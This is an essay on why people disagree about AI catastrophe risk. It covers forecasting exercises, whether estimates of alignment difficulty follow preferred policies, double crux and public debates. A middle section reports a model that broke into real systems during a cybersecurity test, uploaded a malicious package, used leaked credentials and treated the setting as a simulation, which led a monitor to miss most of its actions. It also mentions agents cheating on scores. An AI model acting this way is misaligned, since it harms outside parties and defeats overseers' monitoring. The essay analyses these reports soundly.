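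Like the dispute over the burden of proof, this is a disagreement about what sort of argument should count. It isn't an ordinary factual disagreement, because no single observation would settle it. Nor is it a moral one, since both sides can hate the idea of extinction equally and still disagree about how much to trust a chain of reasoning.

The disagreement over how far to trust long arguments is still partly open to evidence. A commenter on the forum post suggested checking whether the concerned group trusts such arguments on other subjects too. If so, it has a general method, which may be good or bad, but if it trusts them only on AI, it may be making an exception for a conclusion it likes. Another commenter replied that anyone predicting something unprecedented has to rely on theory, whatever style of argument they prefer. Researchers could ask both groups to judge old multi-step predictions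 about technology whose outcomes they don't know, which would show whether either method works better.

Motives could also contribute to the disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues say that the lack of persuasion leaves room for "non-epistemic factors", meaning causes of belief other than evidence and argument, and refer to research on motivated reasoning. One forum commenter thought the concerned group had a greater personal stake, because if its members are right they are among the most important people in history. But superforecasters also have a stake, since their reputations rest on methods that usually favour gradual change. The project did not test either suspicion. It did not randomly assign participants to read about different remedies, so the results can't show whether liking or disliking a policy affected anyone's estimate.

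Two details count slightly against that idea. The three concerned participants who lowered their estimates because of growing political interest in AI risk made the case for strict measures look less urgent, which we would not expect from people exaggerating the danger to promote those measures. The sceptics often argued that society would notice the danger and respond, whereas someone hostile to regulation might find it more convenient to argue that no response will be needed.

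Several sceptics also considered their own low estimates alarming. One wrote that policy should be the same whether the chance of losing 60% of humanity is 1% or 25%, because both were "too damn high". For this person, the disagreement about the odds is not a crux for policy, because both probabilities are above the threshold *p*\*. The organisers could have found out how many others felt the same way by asking every participant for their threshold.

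### How the format can fail

Because Rosenberg and colleagues chose people who disagreed strongly, the gap between 0.12% and 20% doesn't show how far apart experts and superforecasters usually are. Leaving out people with moderate or unsettled views may also have made persuasion less likely. With only 11 people in each group, a few different recruits could have changed which cruxes ranked highest. When the researchers repeatedly drew new samples from the same participants, the order of most of the sceptics' cruxes looked like noise.

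The groups also spent different amounts of time on the project, with a median of 80 hours for the sceptics and 31 for the concerned participants. The sceptics had extra reading and three question-and-answer sessions with specialists in AI risk, but the concerned group had no comparable course in the sceptical case. The project therefore gives better evidence that the case for concern does not persuade these sceptics than that good sceptical arguments do not persuade the concerned group.

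Vague questions can create disagreements or conceal them. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's LessWrong post, one reader asked whether an AI could meet the test for evading deactivation just by starting new copies when someone shut one down, or whether it would have to break into secure computing clusters. If a worried participant imagines the break-in and a sceptic imagines the copying, they would give different forecasts even if they agreed about what each ability would mean. Writing out borderline cases before anyone forecasts would reduce this problem.

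Ten minutes was also too short for some questions. One asked about two AI-caused disasters within three years, the second larger than the first. In the quick version, the median concerned participant would have put the chance of existential catastrophe at 37% if this happened, but in the hour-long version the figure was 17%, so the event went from raising their forecast to lowering it. In the quick version, the sceptics gave a median chance of 15% to the US government adopting at least four of twelve proposed AI policies. In the longer version they gave 50% to its adopting at least five of the same twelve, which can't be more likely than adopting at least four.

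Answers about policy are especially easy to misread. In the hour-long exercise, the concerned group's median estimate was 18% if the government adopted the five policies and about 28% if it did not. The gap might reflect the policies' expected effects, but a government that adopts them may also be more competent, or may be reacting to warning signs that make the danger seem greater. An organiser could isolate the expected effects by asking people to imagine that a coin toss decided whether the policies were adopted.

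Finally, people may not change their minds as they predicted. Concerned participants often said that particular policies would hardly affect their estimates, yet several lowered their estimates when politicians began paying attention to AI. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock et al., 2023) proposes that rival schools of thought stake their reputations on agreed bets and keep scorecards that encourage them to honour the results. Yael, for example, would publicly commit to an estimate of about 19% if testers find no dangerous abilities by the end of 2030. Because the report on the 2023 collaboration uses aliases, outsiders cannot hold the participants to such promises.

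## Testing whether estimates of alignment difficulty follow the preferred remedy

Many estimates of the risk of catastrophe rest on a judgement about how hard alignment will be, and that judgement usually comes with a matching remedy. People who think present methods will fail want to halt AI development. Most people who build AI expect to work out alignment as they go. Others doubt that catastrophic misalignment is likely, and would rather strengthen society's defences than restrict the technology. Each camp may have chosen its remedy because of how hard it thinks alignment will be, or it may have settled on an estimate that suits the remedy it already wanted.

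### Three questions in one

"How hard is alignment?" combines three questions, and a person's remedy depends on which of them worries them.

| Question | Remedy if the answer is no | Remedy if the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|
| Does a solution exist? | A permanent ban | At most a temporary halt |
| Can people find it in time? | A delay, or much faster research | Research alongside development |
| Will developers use it? | Binding rules, inspections and liability | Voluntary standards |

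A single overall estimate hides these differences. Suppose Clara and Daniel are both 95% sure that a solution exists. Clara sees a 30% chance that people will find it in time and a 90% chance that developers will then use it. Daniel puts these chances at 90% and 30%. Multiplying the three probabilities gives each of them a 26% chance of success. A law that raised the chance of developers using a solution to 90% would lift Daniel's estimate to 77% and leave Clara's unchanged. A delay that doubled Clara's chance of people finding a solution in time would lift her estimate to 51%, but would barely change Daniel's because he already thinks there is probably enough time. *AI Survival Stories* (2026) similarly argues that different reasons for expecting humanity to survive call for different responses to the threat.

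The third question is largely about institutions. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell says that safe, aligned AI is possible but that companies won't build it without regulation, because they would have to make their systems "millions of times safer". Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks international coordination and heavy investment in safety could cut the existential risk from misalignment to 7%. Both are predicting how companies and governments will behave as well as how machine learning will develop. Anyone who accepts the view reported in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), that no single company can risk slowing down alone, is also making such predictions.

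This makes a correlation between high estimates of difficulty and support for regulation even harder to interpret. Someone who thinks companies cut corners unless the law stops them will expect alignment to fail more often and will also want more regulation. Both opinions follow from the same belief about companies, so neither has to distort the other. To test for distortion, we need to know which of the three questions a person is answering and what policy they are assuming.

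### Three positions and their remedies

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the bleakest answer to the second question. The central claim of their 2025 book, quoted in Lawfare's review, is that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques". They don't think alignment is impossible. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky wrote that people could overcome every difficulty he lists with 100 years and unlimited retries. He expects them to have much less time, and only one try at the point where failure is fatal.

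Their organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives its reasons in *The Problem*. Training rewards a system for how it behaves and gives developers no way to check what goals it has acquired. Evolution selected humans for having descendants, but gave them a taste for sugar and fat that now leads them to eat junk food. A superintelligence could likewise end up pursuing something that resembled its developers' aims only during training. Many of the problems would not appear in weaker systems. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

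That argument alone might support a huge research programme instead of a halt. MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* rejects this alternative, arguing that even a well-funded crash programme could not correctly identify adequate solutions. MIRI therefore wants a global ban on developing superintelligence, probably for a long time, and an "off-switch", meaning the systems and institutions needed to enforce a ban. The claim about identifying solutions deserves particular scrutiny because the case for a halt over a crash programme is much weaker without it.

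Developers are more hopeful about the second question, though less so than their critics sometimes suggest. In September 2026 Anthropic wrote that current training methods can probably fix the failures it had found in its models, but that making extremely powerful future models robustly aligned is "an unsolved technical challenge". Jan Leike, who leads its alignment science team, told Transformer that safeguards can evolve "incrementally with our models". In June the company had warned in *When AI builds itself* that AI systems able to build their own successors might increase the risk of losing control. Fortune (2026) described this as urging an industry-wide pause, but in the sentence quoted by Scientific American, Anthropic wrote only that it would be good to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" so that alignment research can keep up.

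Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think both camps rely too much on aligning the model. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they discuss, and deception by AI systems "a mere engineering problem". They expect organisations to test a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. They argue that a robot that stole paperclips because someone had asked for them quickly would soon be switched off and redesigned. They think the main defences lie outside the model, in secure infrastructure, financial controls and human oversight.

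They therefore prefer resilience (preparing to withstand shocks) to what they call nonproliferation, which includes requiring licences to build powerful models and banning their open release. They argue that nonproliferation would concentrate power in a few companies and leave everyone exposed if one widely used model failed. They also argue on principle that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. That principle may give them a motive for doubting the danger. But they want governments to be ready to change course if AI develops differently than they expect, and they say that three of their four groups of resilience policies would help even if their view of AI is wrong.

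### People who break the pattern

If people chose their estimates to suit their remedies, few would hold beliefs that fit poorly with the policy they support. Exceptions are easy to find. *Comments on MIRI's The Problem* agrees with much of MIRI's account of the danger and strongly supports building an off-switch, but says a long halt would be expensive and risky. Conversely, *AI is not normal technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI but says their policy conclusions may be right, because slowing down would weaken defences against adversaries who kept going.

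The largest group of exceptions works in the industry. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that becomes necessary, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). A copy of the signatory list on GitHub, *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), contains 1,134 entries, some of them anonymous, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google. One signatory, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, and he runs Anthropic, one of the companies building the technology.

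Dean Ball, who argued against Tegmark's ban in 2025, also signed, and the list gives his job as head of strategic futures at OpenAI. He has not necessarily reversed himself, because someone can want the means to slow down and still oppose a ban or a licence. However, someone who dismissed the danger because he disliked government control would have had little reason to sign. Ball's signature would be stronger evidence if OpenAI had opposed the statement, but thezvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

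Some of these combinations are less odd than they look. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that developers are partly driven by the thought that "If we don't do it, somebody else will", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. If that is true, a company that stops does little to reduce the risk, so its staff can believe there is a 25% chance of disaster and keep working without contradicting themselves. In the threshold formula, they accept a high *p* but think *r* is close to zero for stopping alone.

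But "somebody else will" is a convenient belief for anyone who wants to build AI. Krueger thinks it is mistaken, because governments could control the supply of specialised chips. So if someone building AI admits that the risk is high, this shows only that they haven't adjusted their estimate of the danger to suit their work. They could still have adjusted their estimate of what stopping would achieve. The same is true of a campaigner who gives a moderate estimate of the danger but never doubts that a global ban would hold.

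We also can't tell from a few striking cases how common the exceptions are. People notice these cases because they are unusual, and the signatories selected themselves.

### What changed first?

A change of mind can help show whether the belief or the preferred remedy came first. If someone raised their estimate of alignment difficulty two years before they began campaigning for a halt to AI development, their wish for a halt is less likely to explain the estimate than if they had campaigned first.

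MIRI fits the first description. It had studied technical alignment for about two decades. By the time Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin* in 2022, he thought the field was not on course to succeed, and he and Soares came to regard their own research as a failure. MIRI then turned to policy, and the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* made international cooperation to halt AI progress a priority. The halt was a fallback after they lost confidence in technical research, the remedy they had worked on for most of their careers.

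This counts against the idea that people became pessimistic because they favored bans, but it doesn't rule out other motives. A researcher whose own approach has failed may prefer to believe that no one can solve the problem. That would also be motivated reasoning, but the motive would be unrelated to policy.

Adrià Garriga-Alonso moved in the other direction. He told Transformer that he left his job in AI safety in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He had come to think that current methods would be enough, since models learn to understand human values from their training text, and developers can fail many times and learn from it. By his account, the belief came first and led him to leave, although it would have been more convenient for him to conclude that the field still needed him.

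A month later David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. He assumed no further progress in alignment research when he gave the new figure, so expecting a favourite research programme to succeed can't be why he lowered it. He said that current models were more aligned than he had expected, and he was optimistic about using weaker but trusted models to supervise stronger ones.

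These histories mostly rely on people's own accounts, and people like to present their conclusions as following from the evidence. Someone may also have disliked regulation, or wanted a halt, for years before saying so. A lasting preference can't by itself explain why an estimate changed when it did, but it could affect which new evidence the person found persuasive.

### How the camps read Anthropic's incidents

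A better check is to compare how people who favor different remedies interpret the same evidence. Two results from 2026 are directly relevant to alignment, one mostly discouraging and the other mostly encouraging.

The discouraging one is Anthropic's September assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but an outside partner's mistake had left them connected. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described the setting as a simulation.

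Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July, treated the incidents as closer to operational failures. By September the company had withdrawn that reading. Its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points midway through the incident with stronger clues that the internet was real, and the model continued much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. They concluded that it had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and that it was reckless in pursuing its task. Tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe.

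Each camp can find support in these incidents, judging by the positions it had already published. MIRI had predicted that developers would struggle to see what their systems were really pursuing. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat them as if nothing real was at stake. When the researchers removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that ordinary network isolation would have prevented the incidents. They could add that other safeguards, used in Anthropic's products but switched off for the tests, would have blocked the three incidents Anthropic studied closely. They recommend defences of this kind. Developers can point out that newer models did better. In a simulated version of the task, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time,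 compared with roughly 30% for two later models.

Some details are awkward for each position. The models never strayed from the task or tried to hide what they had done, which is milder than the scheming MIRI fears from more capable systems. Narayanan and Kapoor expected a system to prove itself reliable before it got access to anything important, but Mythos 5 got access by accident. The most awkward detail for developers concerns the third question, whether they will use the solutions they have. Anthropic had trained one version of Mythos 5 with exercises that rewarded it for accepting failure when a task was impossible. It released a version without them, partly because employees found that version much more usable. There was also weak evidence that the exercises made the model lazy. Anthropic now says that leaving them out was a mistake and probably made the model less aligned.

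The incidents also seem to have strengthened people's existing policy preferences. A week before the assessment, the sponsors of three state AI safety laws called the summer's incidents a "warning shot" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). Anthropic used the same phrase and cited the incidents as a reason for the coordinated pacing it already supported. We would expect this if both were reading the evidence to suit their remedies, but also if they had chosen those remedies because they foresaw this sort of incident.

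### How they read the automated researchers

The encouraging result comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). Teams of AI agents tried to reduce ten known failures, such as deception and flattery, in small open models. Each agent proposed a training method, spent about half an hour training a model with it, saw the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The best methods reduced all ten failures and also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

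For comparison, 28 experienced researchers each spent up to eight hours devising a method for one of seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents' method closed 85% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, while the human idea closed 20%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts, so it owes something to luck.

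For developers, this is evidence that alignment research can speed up along with everything else. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) had asked in April whether AI could help alignment keep up. In a further test, an AI agent spent about 60 hours devising training data for an early version of a more capable model. That version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model, which had received the company's full alignment training.

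MIRI's argument implies a different reading, because the agents produced many candidate solutions to problems that people already knew how to measure, whereas MIRI doubts that anyone could recognise a correct solution for superintelligence. Chen and colleagues concede that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise, and that agents have nothing to aim at when a failure has no test. They also think alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities, because feedback on capabilities is easier to get. About 2.4% of the agents' attempts involved cheating, mostly by resubmitting the same model to try for a luckier score. The result is good news about the second question for known failures, but it does not test the hardest part of MIRI's claim.

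### Is good news held to the same standard as bad?

Someone can reasonably react more strongly to a failed safety test than to a passed one. Suppose they think a model has a 50% chance of being aligned. An aligned model would pass a certain test 95% of the time, and a misaligned one 80% of the time, because a misaligned model can behave well when it needs to. By Bayes' rule, a pass should raise their estimate only to 54%, while a failure should lower it to 20%.

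This asymmetry has a limit. If a pass is no evidence at all, aligned and misaligned models must be equally likely to pass. They are then equally likely to fail, so a failure is no evidence either. A pessimist who treats the Mythos 5 incident as important evidence should therefore give at least a little weight to the lower rates of harmful behaviour in later models, unless those tests are much less informative. An optimist who dismisses the incident because it happened in artificial conditions should be equally cautious about improvements measured in such conditions.

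Narayanan and Kapoor argue that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in practice, since passing the bar exam is weak evidence of the ability to practise law. By the same reasoning, better scores on deception benchmarks should not reassure them much. If they doubted capability benchmarks but trusted safety benchmarks, that would suggest they were protecting a conclusion.

### Careers, money and colleagues

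People who work on AI have a personal stake in these judgements as well as preferences about policy. Fortune noted that Anthropic was worth almost $1 trillion and preparing to go public when it published its warning in June. If its staff believe that alignment is manageable, they can keep their salaries and shares with a clear conscience. Their support for a coordinated slowdown is only modest evidence that they are sincere, because no company has to slow down until the others agree. However, 267 of the 1,134 entries on the copied list are anonymous, which suggests that some employees thought even this statement might harm them at work, though others may simply value their privacy.

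Alignment researchers face a different pressure, because their jobs make most sense if the problem is serious and research can solve it. Deciding that it is nearly solved or hopeless removes the reason for the work. Career pressure should therefore push them towards "hard but tractable", although critics often assume it pushes them towards the most alarming estimate. Garriga-Alonso and MIRI's leaders both moved away from the "hard but tractable" view, at some sacrifice. MIRI's incentives have since changed, because it now campaigns for a global ban and its leaders wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It would be embarrassing and expensive for MIRI to discover that alignment was going well.

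Independent critics have reputations to protect too. Narayanan and Kapoor say much of their work is meant to give the "normal technology" view a firmer intellectual basis, so a serious case of catastrophic misalignment would damage that project.

Friends and allies may influence people's estimates of the danger as much as money does. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, people sceptical of catastrophic risk formed a camp in 2024, largely during the fight over California's AI safety bill. If so, opposition to a remedy helped create the group, and its members may since have adopted one another's estimates. The older AI safety community could have spread its beliefs in a similar way. Such loyalties, as well as different ideas of what AI is, might help explain the clusters of opinion that Field found among experts. But doubt about the danger also seems to have contributed to opposition to the bill,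 since Narayanan and Kapoor say that many of its opponents thought the government was overstepping its authority because they found the case for danger unconvincing.

### Why an experiment would still be needed

None of these checks changes the remedy while keeping the person and the evidence the same, and nobody can rerun Yudkowsky or Amodei without their past commitments. Anthropic's researchers could come much closer with Mythos 5. They reran it from the same point with altered evidence, and they showed individual pieces of what it had seen to separate copies of the model, without the task that came before. Those copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system.

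Researchers could instead adapt the three-group experiment on AI risk for alignment experts. Each expert would read a summary of an unpublished result with a call for a halt, a call for more research funding or no recommendation attached, and then answer the three questions about alignment separately. Detecting a 10-point shift would require about 1,155 experts, roughly as many people as signed "Pacing the Frontier". Until someone runs that experiment, the documented cases can make a particular accusation of bias more or less plausible, but they can't show how much of the disagreement about alignment comes from the remedies people prefer.

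## Finding the crux in conversation and public debate

Two people who disagree about AI can find out what divides them by asking each other. The best-known method is double crux. Instructors at the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Californian non-profit known for its workshops on reasoning, developed it in the 2010s. A double crux is a claim that two people disagree about, where either would change sides in the larger dispute if they changed their mind about the claim.

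### The double crux procedure

CFAR sets out five steps:

1. Find a disagreement. A difference in confidence will do, such as 60% against 90%.
2. Make it precise. Define the terms, choose a specific case and, where possible, discuss what to do rather than what to believe.
3. Look for a double crux. Each person first lists alone what would change their mind, and then they compare lists.
4. Check it. Each person imagines learning the answer and notices whether they would still hesitate to change sides.
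5. Repeat, treating the double crux as the new disagreement, until you reach something that you can look up or test.

In an ordinary argument, people have a reason to hide what their opinion rests on. Sabien gives the example of someone who hides their real crux among eleven supporting points, so that their opponent wastes time on the other ten. Double crux avoids this waste by having each person name their own crux, since they know their own reasons far better than the other can guess them. It succeeds when both people accept the same if-then statements, even if they still disagree about whether the "if" part is true.

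Both people have to want to find the crux. CFAR warns that someone who already feels attacked may hear a question about their underlying reasons as a trap, and advises people to reveal their own reasons first.

CFAR's instructions for double crux also favour questions of fact, telling people to discuss what they could observe rather than what is good or bad. Sabien reasons that if two moral, intelligent people disagree, they must have different underlying beliefs. That doesn't follow, because they can expect the same outcomes and weigh them differently. Anyone who uses double crux on AI policy therefore has to look for value cruxes deliberately.

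### Working through a halt to AI development

Suppose Nora wants to halt AI development and Owen doesn't. They first clarify that, under Nora's proposal, the US and China would stop anyone from training a system more capable than today's best, and that this would last ten years. Owen had thought Nora also wanted hospitals to give up the AI they already use, so the clarification resolves part of their disagreement.

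Each then lists what would change their mind. Nora would abandon the halt if the danger were negligible, if researchers could learn nothing useful in ten years, or if countries could cheat without anyone noticing. Owen would accept the halt if inspectors could reliably catch cheats, because he expects that otherwise only the honest countries would stop. Cheating is on both lists, so their double crux is whether inspectors could discover a large secret training run within three months. The crux is empirical, and governments could test it by hiding some data centres and sending inspectors to look for them.

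Owen now imagines that the inspectors find every one, and notices that he still doesn't want the halt. What bothers him is that patients would die waiting for treatments that AI could have helped to discover. The two repeat the procedure, this time assuming some figures for the sake of argument. The halt would reduce the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.5%, and the delay to medicine would cost 60 million lives. With 8 billion people alive, the lower risk would save

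0.005 × 8 billion = 40 million lives

on average. Owen counts only people now alive, so for him the halt costs more than it saves. Nora also counts the people who might live later. The halt breaks even if extinction would be as bad as losing 60 million / 0.005, or 12 billion, present lives. People now alive account for 8 billion of these. Both can therefore agree that the halt is worthwhile if the rest of humanity's future matters more than 4 billion present lives, and not otherwise. This is a double crux too, but it is a value crux, and no inspection would settle it.

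It is a crux only with these figures. If the halt reduced the risk by one percentage point, it would on average save 80 million people alive today, and Owen should support it even with his current values.

### Three test questions

When there is no time for the whole procedure, three questions can give a quick diagnosis. Each of the first two changes one term of the threshold formula.

*Would you support the remedy if the risk were certain?* This question sets *p* to 100%. People who say no must object to the remedy itself, because they either expect it to fail or think its drawbacks are too great even then. A yes shows only that the person's threshold is below 100%, as nearly everyone's is. The question should be worded "certain unless we act", or people may reject the remedy because they think the disaster would happen anyway.

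*Would you accept the risk estimate if the remedy cost nothing?* This question sets *C* to zero, which should not change *p*. Someone who rejects an estimate of 10% but would accept it if the remedy were free may be showing solution aversion. Asking for a number in both cases is best. People worried about AI risk should face the same test, for example by saying whether they would keep their estimate if they hated the only remedy.

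People who answer the question "What result would change your policy view?" by naming an observation probably have an empirical crux. They should write that observation down with a date, since unwelcome results are easy to explain away afterwards.

The table applies the questions to people who oppose a remedy.

| Support it if the risk were certain? | Accept the estimate if the remedy were free? | Result that would change their view | What this suggests | How it can mislead |
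|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Evidence of greater danger | They disagree about the odds | Their threshold may also be unusually high |
| Yes | Yes, but not otherwise | Evidence of greater danger | Dislike of the remedy lowers their estimate | They may only mean that free precautions are sensible |
| Yes | They already accept it | Only a much higher risk | They have a higher threshold | They may expect the remedy to do little, which is a factual belief |
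| No | No | Evidence that the remedy works | They disagree about its effects | A practical objection may be covering for a principle |
| No | Either answer | None | They object on principle | They may have many reasons, none decisive alone |

Owen's first answers would have put him in the fourth row if he had also doubted the danger. His practical objection was sincere, but he had another that only the checking step revealed. The answers are therefore more useful for choosing the next question than for judging someone.

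### Does double crux work?

Nobody really knows whether the technique works. According to Sabien's chapter, it "has yet to receive formal study". That remark may date from 2016, since the text has hardly changed since then according to the introduction to the *CFAR Handbook*, but no controlled trial appears to have followed.

The remaining evidence is anecdotal. In the comments on Sabien's 2017 post about the method, a member of a Chicago discussion group reported moderate success. Pairs spent about 15 minutes on their first double crux, and most of the conversations broke down after that. Another group tried to practise on organ donation but got stuck because everyone was in favour of it. A reader of the handbook chapter described people who argued about a surgeon's technique without knowing any medicine. They searched their own opinions for a crux when they should have consulted a textbook.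 Two people with no training in machine learning could easily make the same mistake when discussing alignment.

Even when a double crux conversation succeeds, finding the crux might have contributed little. One commenter suggested that the method may help mainly by giving people something to do other than try to win. To test this, researchers could randomly assign pairs either to double crux or to an equally long conversation in which they only try to understand each other. If the topics had known answers, the researchers could reveal the truth about each pair's supposed crux and see whether anyone changed sides.

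A more basic objection is that many beliefs don't rest on any single crux. CFAR mentions people who have something like eight reasons, any five of which would be enough. Such a person could lose three of the eight and keep their opinion, so no single reason is a crux. They are still open to evidence, since losing a fourth reason would change their mind. But if asked what result would change their view, they will truthfully say that no single result would, and may look dogmatic. CFAR advises such people to say so and carry on in whatever way seems best. It would be more useful to ask how far each result would move them, as the organisers of the forecasting collaboration did.

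Other commenters doubted whether the method suits questions about what people *should* do, because the answer depends on what "should" means. The reply was that people can convert a "should" into more specific claims. That worked well for Nora and Owen, but one of the claims they ended up with was still about values.

### The Munk Debate

A public debate rewards speakers for winning. On 22 June 2023, a Munk Debate in Toronto considered the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat" (Munk Debates, *Artificial Intelligence Debate*, 2023). Tegmark argued for it with Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks. LeCun argued against it with Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute. Karl von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023) describes six-minute opening statements, short rebuttals, about 40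 minutes of discussion and closing statements.

Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion, and 92% said they were prepared to change their minds. Afterwards 64% supported it, so Munk Debates declared the opponents the winners. It also announced that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions, but that figure is only the net change. The result would be the same if 20% had switched to "no" and 17% to "yes".

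It is also possible that nobody changed their mind. The voting system broke down at the end, and people voted later by email. If 50% of the motion's opponents replied but only 44% of its supporters did, support would appear to fall from 67% to 64%.

The motion was about a fact, but the speakers also argued about policy. In von Wendt's summary, LeCun warned that too much caution would stifle innovation, and Mitchell warned that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harms AI is already doing. Both points could be right even if the threat is real. They concern the downsides of a remedy and the importance of other problems, so they depend partly on values. Because the audience voted only on this motion, we can't tell whether a listener who switched to "no" had come to think AI safer or caution more harmful. Differences in values came up in the debate, but nobody separated them from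 the factual question.

Even a careful listener could get the claims wrong. Von Wendt, who sympathised with Bengio, first recorded him as putting the chance of an existential catastrophe at 10% to 50%. Bengio wrote in to say that the figure was for superhuman AI and that it came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop.

The moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, came closer to a crux in interviews he recorded with each speaker before the debate (The Hub, 2023). LeCun told him that current chatbots are "intrinsically unsafe" and would still be unsafe if companies reached human-level intelligence by scaling them up. He didn't expect that to happen, and bet that such systems would disappear within five years. He also said that if engineers could not make a powerful AI safe, "we're just not going to build it". Tegmark told Griffiths that commercial pressure had already thrown "all our wisdom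 out the window".

These answers suggest a double crux, namely whether companies would refrain from building a powerful system that they could not make safe. LeCun would lose one of his main reasons for confidence if he became convinced that they would build it anyway, and Tegmark would have much less reason to call for a pause if he became convinced that they would stop. This is an empirical question about institutions, and companies' behaviour since 2023 bears on it. But when Griffiths asked LeCun what he would need to see to become concerned, LeCun explained why he disagreed with another scientist and did not name anything that would change his mind.

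### Yudkowsky and Christiano in writing

People who argue in writing have more time and no vote to win. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed how suddenly AI would transform the world. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had argued in an earlier essay that world output would double over some four-year period before it ever doubled in a single year. Yudkowsky expected the economy to grow much as usual until a superintelligence killed everyone.

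They disagreed about causes as well as forecasts. Yudkowsky argued that a small improvement in AI could have an enormous effect, because humans have nearly the same brains as chimpanzees but far more influence on the world. Christiano had replied in his essay that evolution wasn't selecting animals for usefulness, whereas engineers are trying to make AI useful, so AI's usefulness should grow more steadily.

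Yudkowsky complained repeatedly that the essay misdescribed his position. He also suspected Christiano of wishful thinking for predicting that people would probably be alarmed well before AI became incredibly powerful. Yudkowsky replied that there is "a pleasure in imagining a world" in which events prove you right and suddenly put your favourite policies on the table, and he cited governments' response to Covid as a reason to doubt that this would happen. Christiano was also worried about AI, and Yudkowsky was accusing him of motivated reasoning about how tractable the problem was rather than how serious it was.

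The two men then looked for something to bet on. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, records the one clear result. He gave a probability of 8% that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. By Bayes' rule, a reader who trusted them equally should then shift their trust by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to what happened:

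- if an AI won gold, 16% / 8% = 2, in Yudkowsky's favour
- if none did, 92% / 84% = 1.1, in Christiano's favour

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. But Christiano had already agreed with a reader that such a result shouldn't double anyone's trust in Yudkowsky, since neither he nor Yudkowsky had thought hard about the question. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) adds that the medals revealed little about progress, because the five problems the systems solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve. Christiano and Yudkowsky had also been arguing about how suddenly AI will become powerful, and the medals are better evidence about how soon it will.

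Christiano and Yudkowsky failed to find better bets. Christiano wrote that they could find no "clean disagreements that would resolve before the end of days". He offered a bet on several years of very fast economic growth before 2045, but admitted that Yudkowsky could hardly win it until the world was about to end.

The exchange revealed almost no difference in values. Both men wanted to prevent an AI catastrophe, but they disagreed about what would happen and why. This suggests that a deep disagreement about AI doesn't have to come from a difference in values, although two people who chose to debate each other can't show how common such cases are.

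### A joint statement by rivals

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) lists what two rival camps agree on. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote it with some of the people behind "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and quickly becomes superintelligent. The magazine Asterisk published the statement in November 2025. It grew out of a workshop that July, where members of both camps spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and, to their surprise, found none.

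Nicholas Carlini, who had talked to both sides, wrote the first draft, and the others rewrote it until they thought it represented their views. This procedure makes it harder for anyone to misdescribe an opponent, as Yudkowsky complained Christiano's essay had done.

The statement has eleven points, and two of them together come close to what CFAR counts as success. Both camps accept that AI will be a fairly ordinary technology until "strong AGI" exists, meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper. Both also accept that if people build and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, the world will not be normal at all. They disagree about whether people will do so, which is an empirical crux. The median forecasts of the three "AI 2027" authors were 2030, 2033 and 2035, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI at many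 jobs for at least 50 years.

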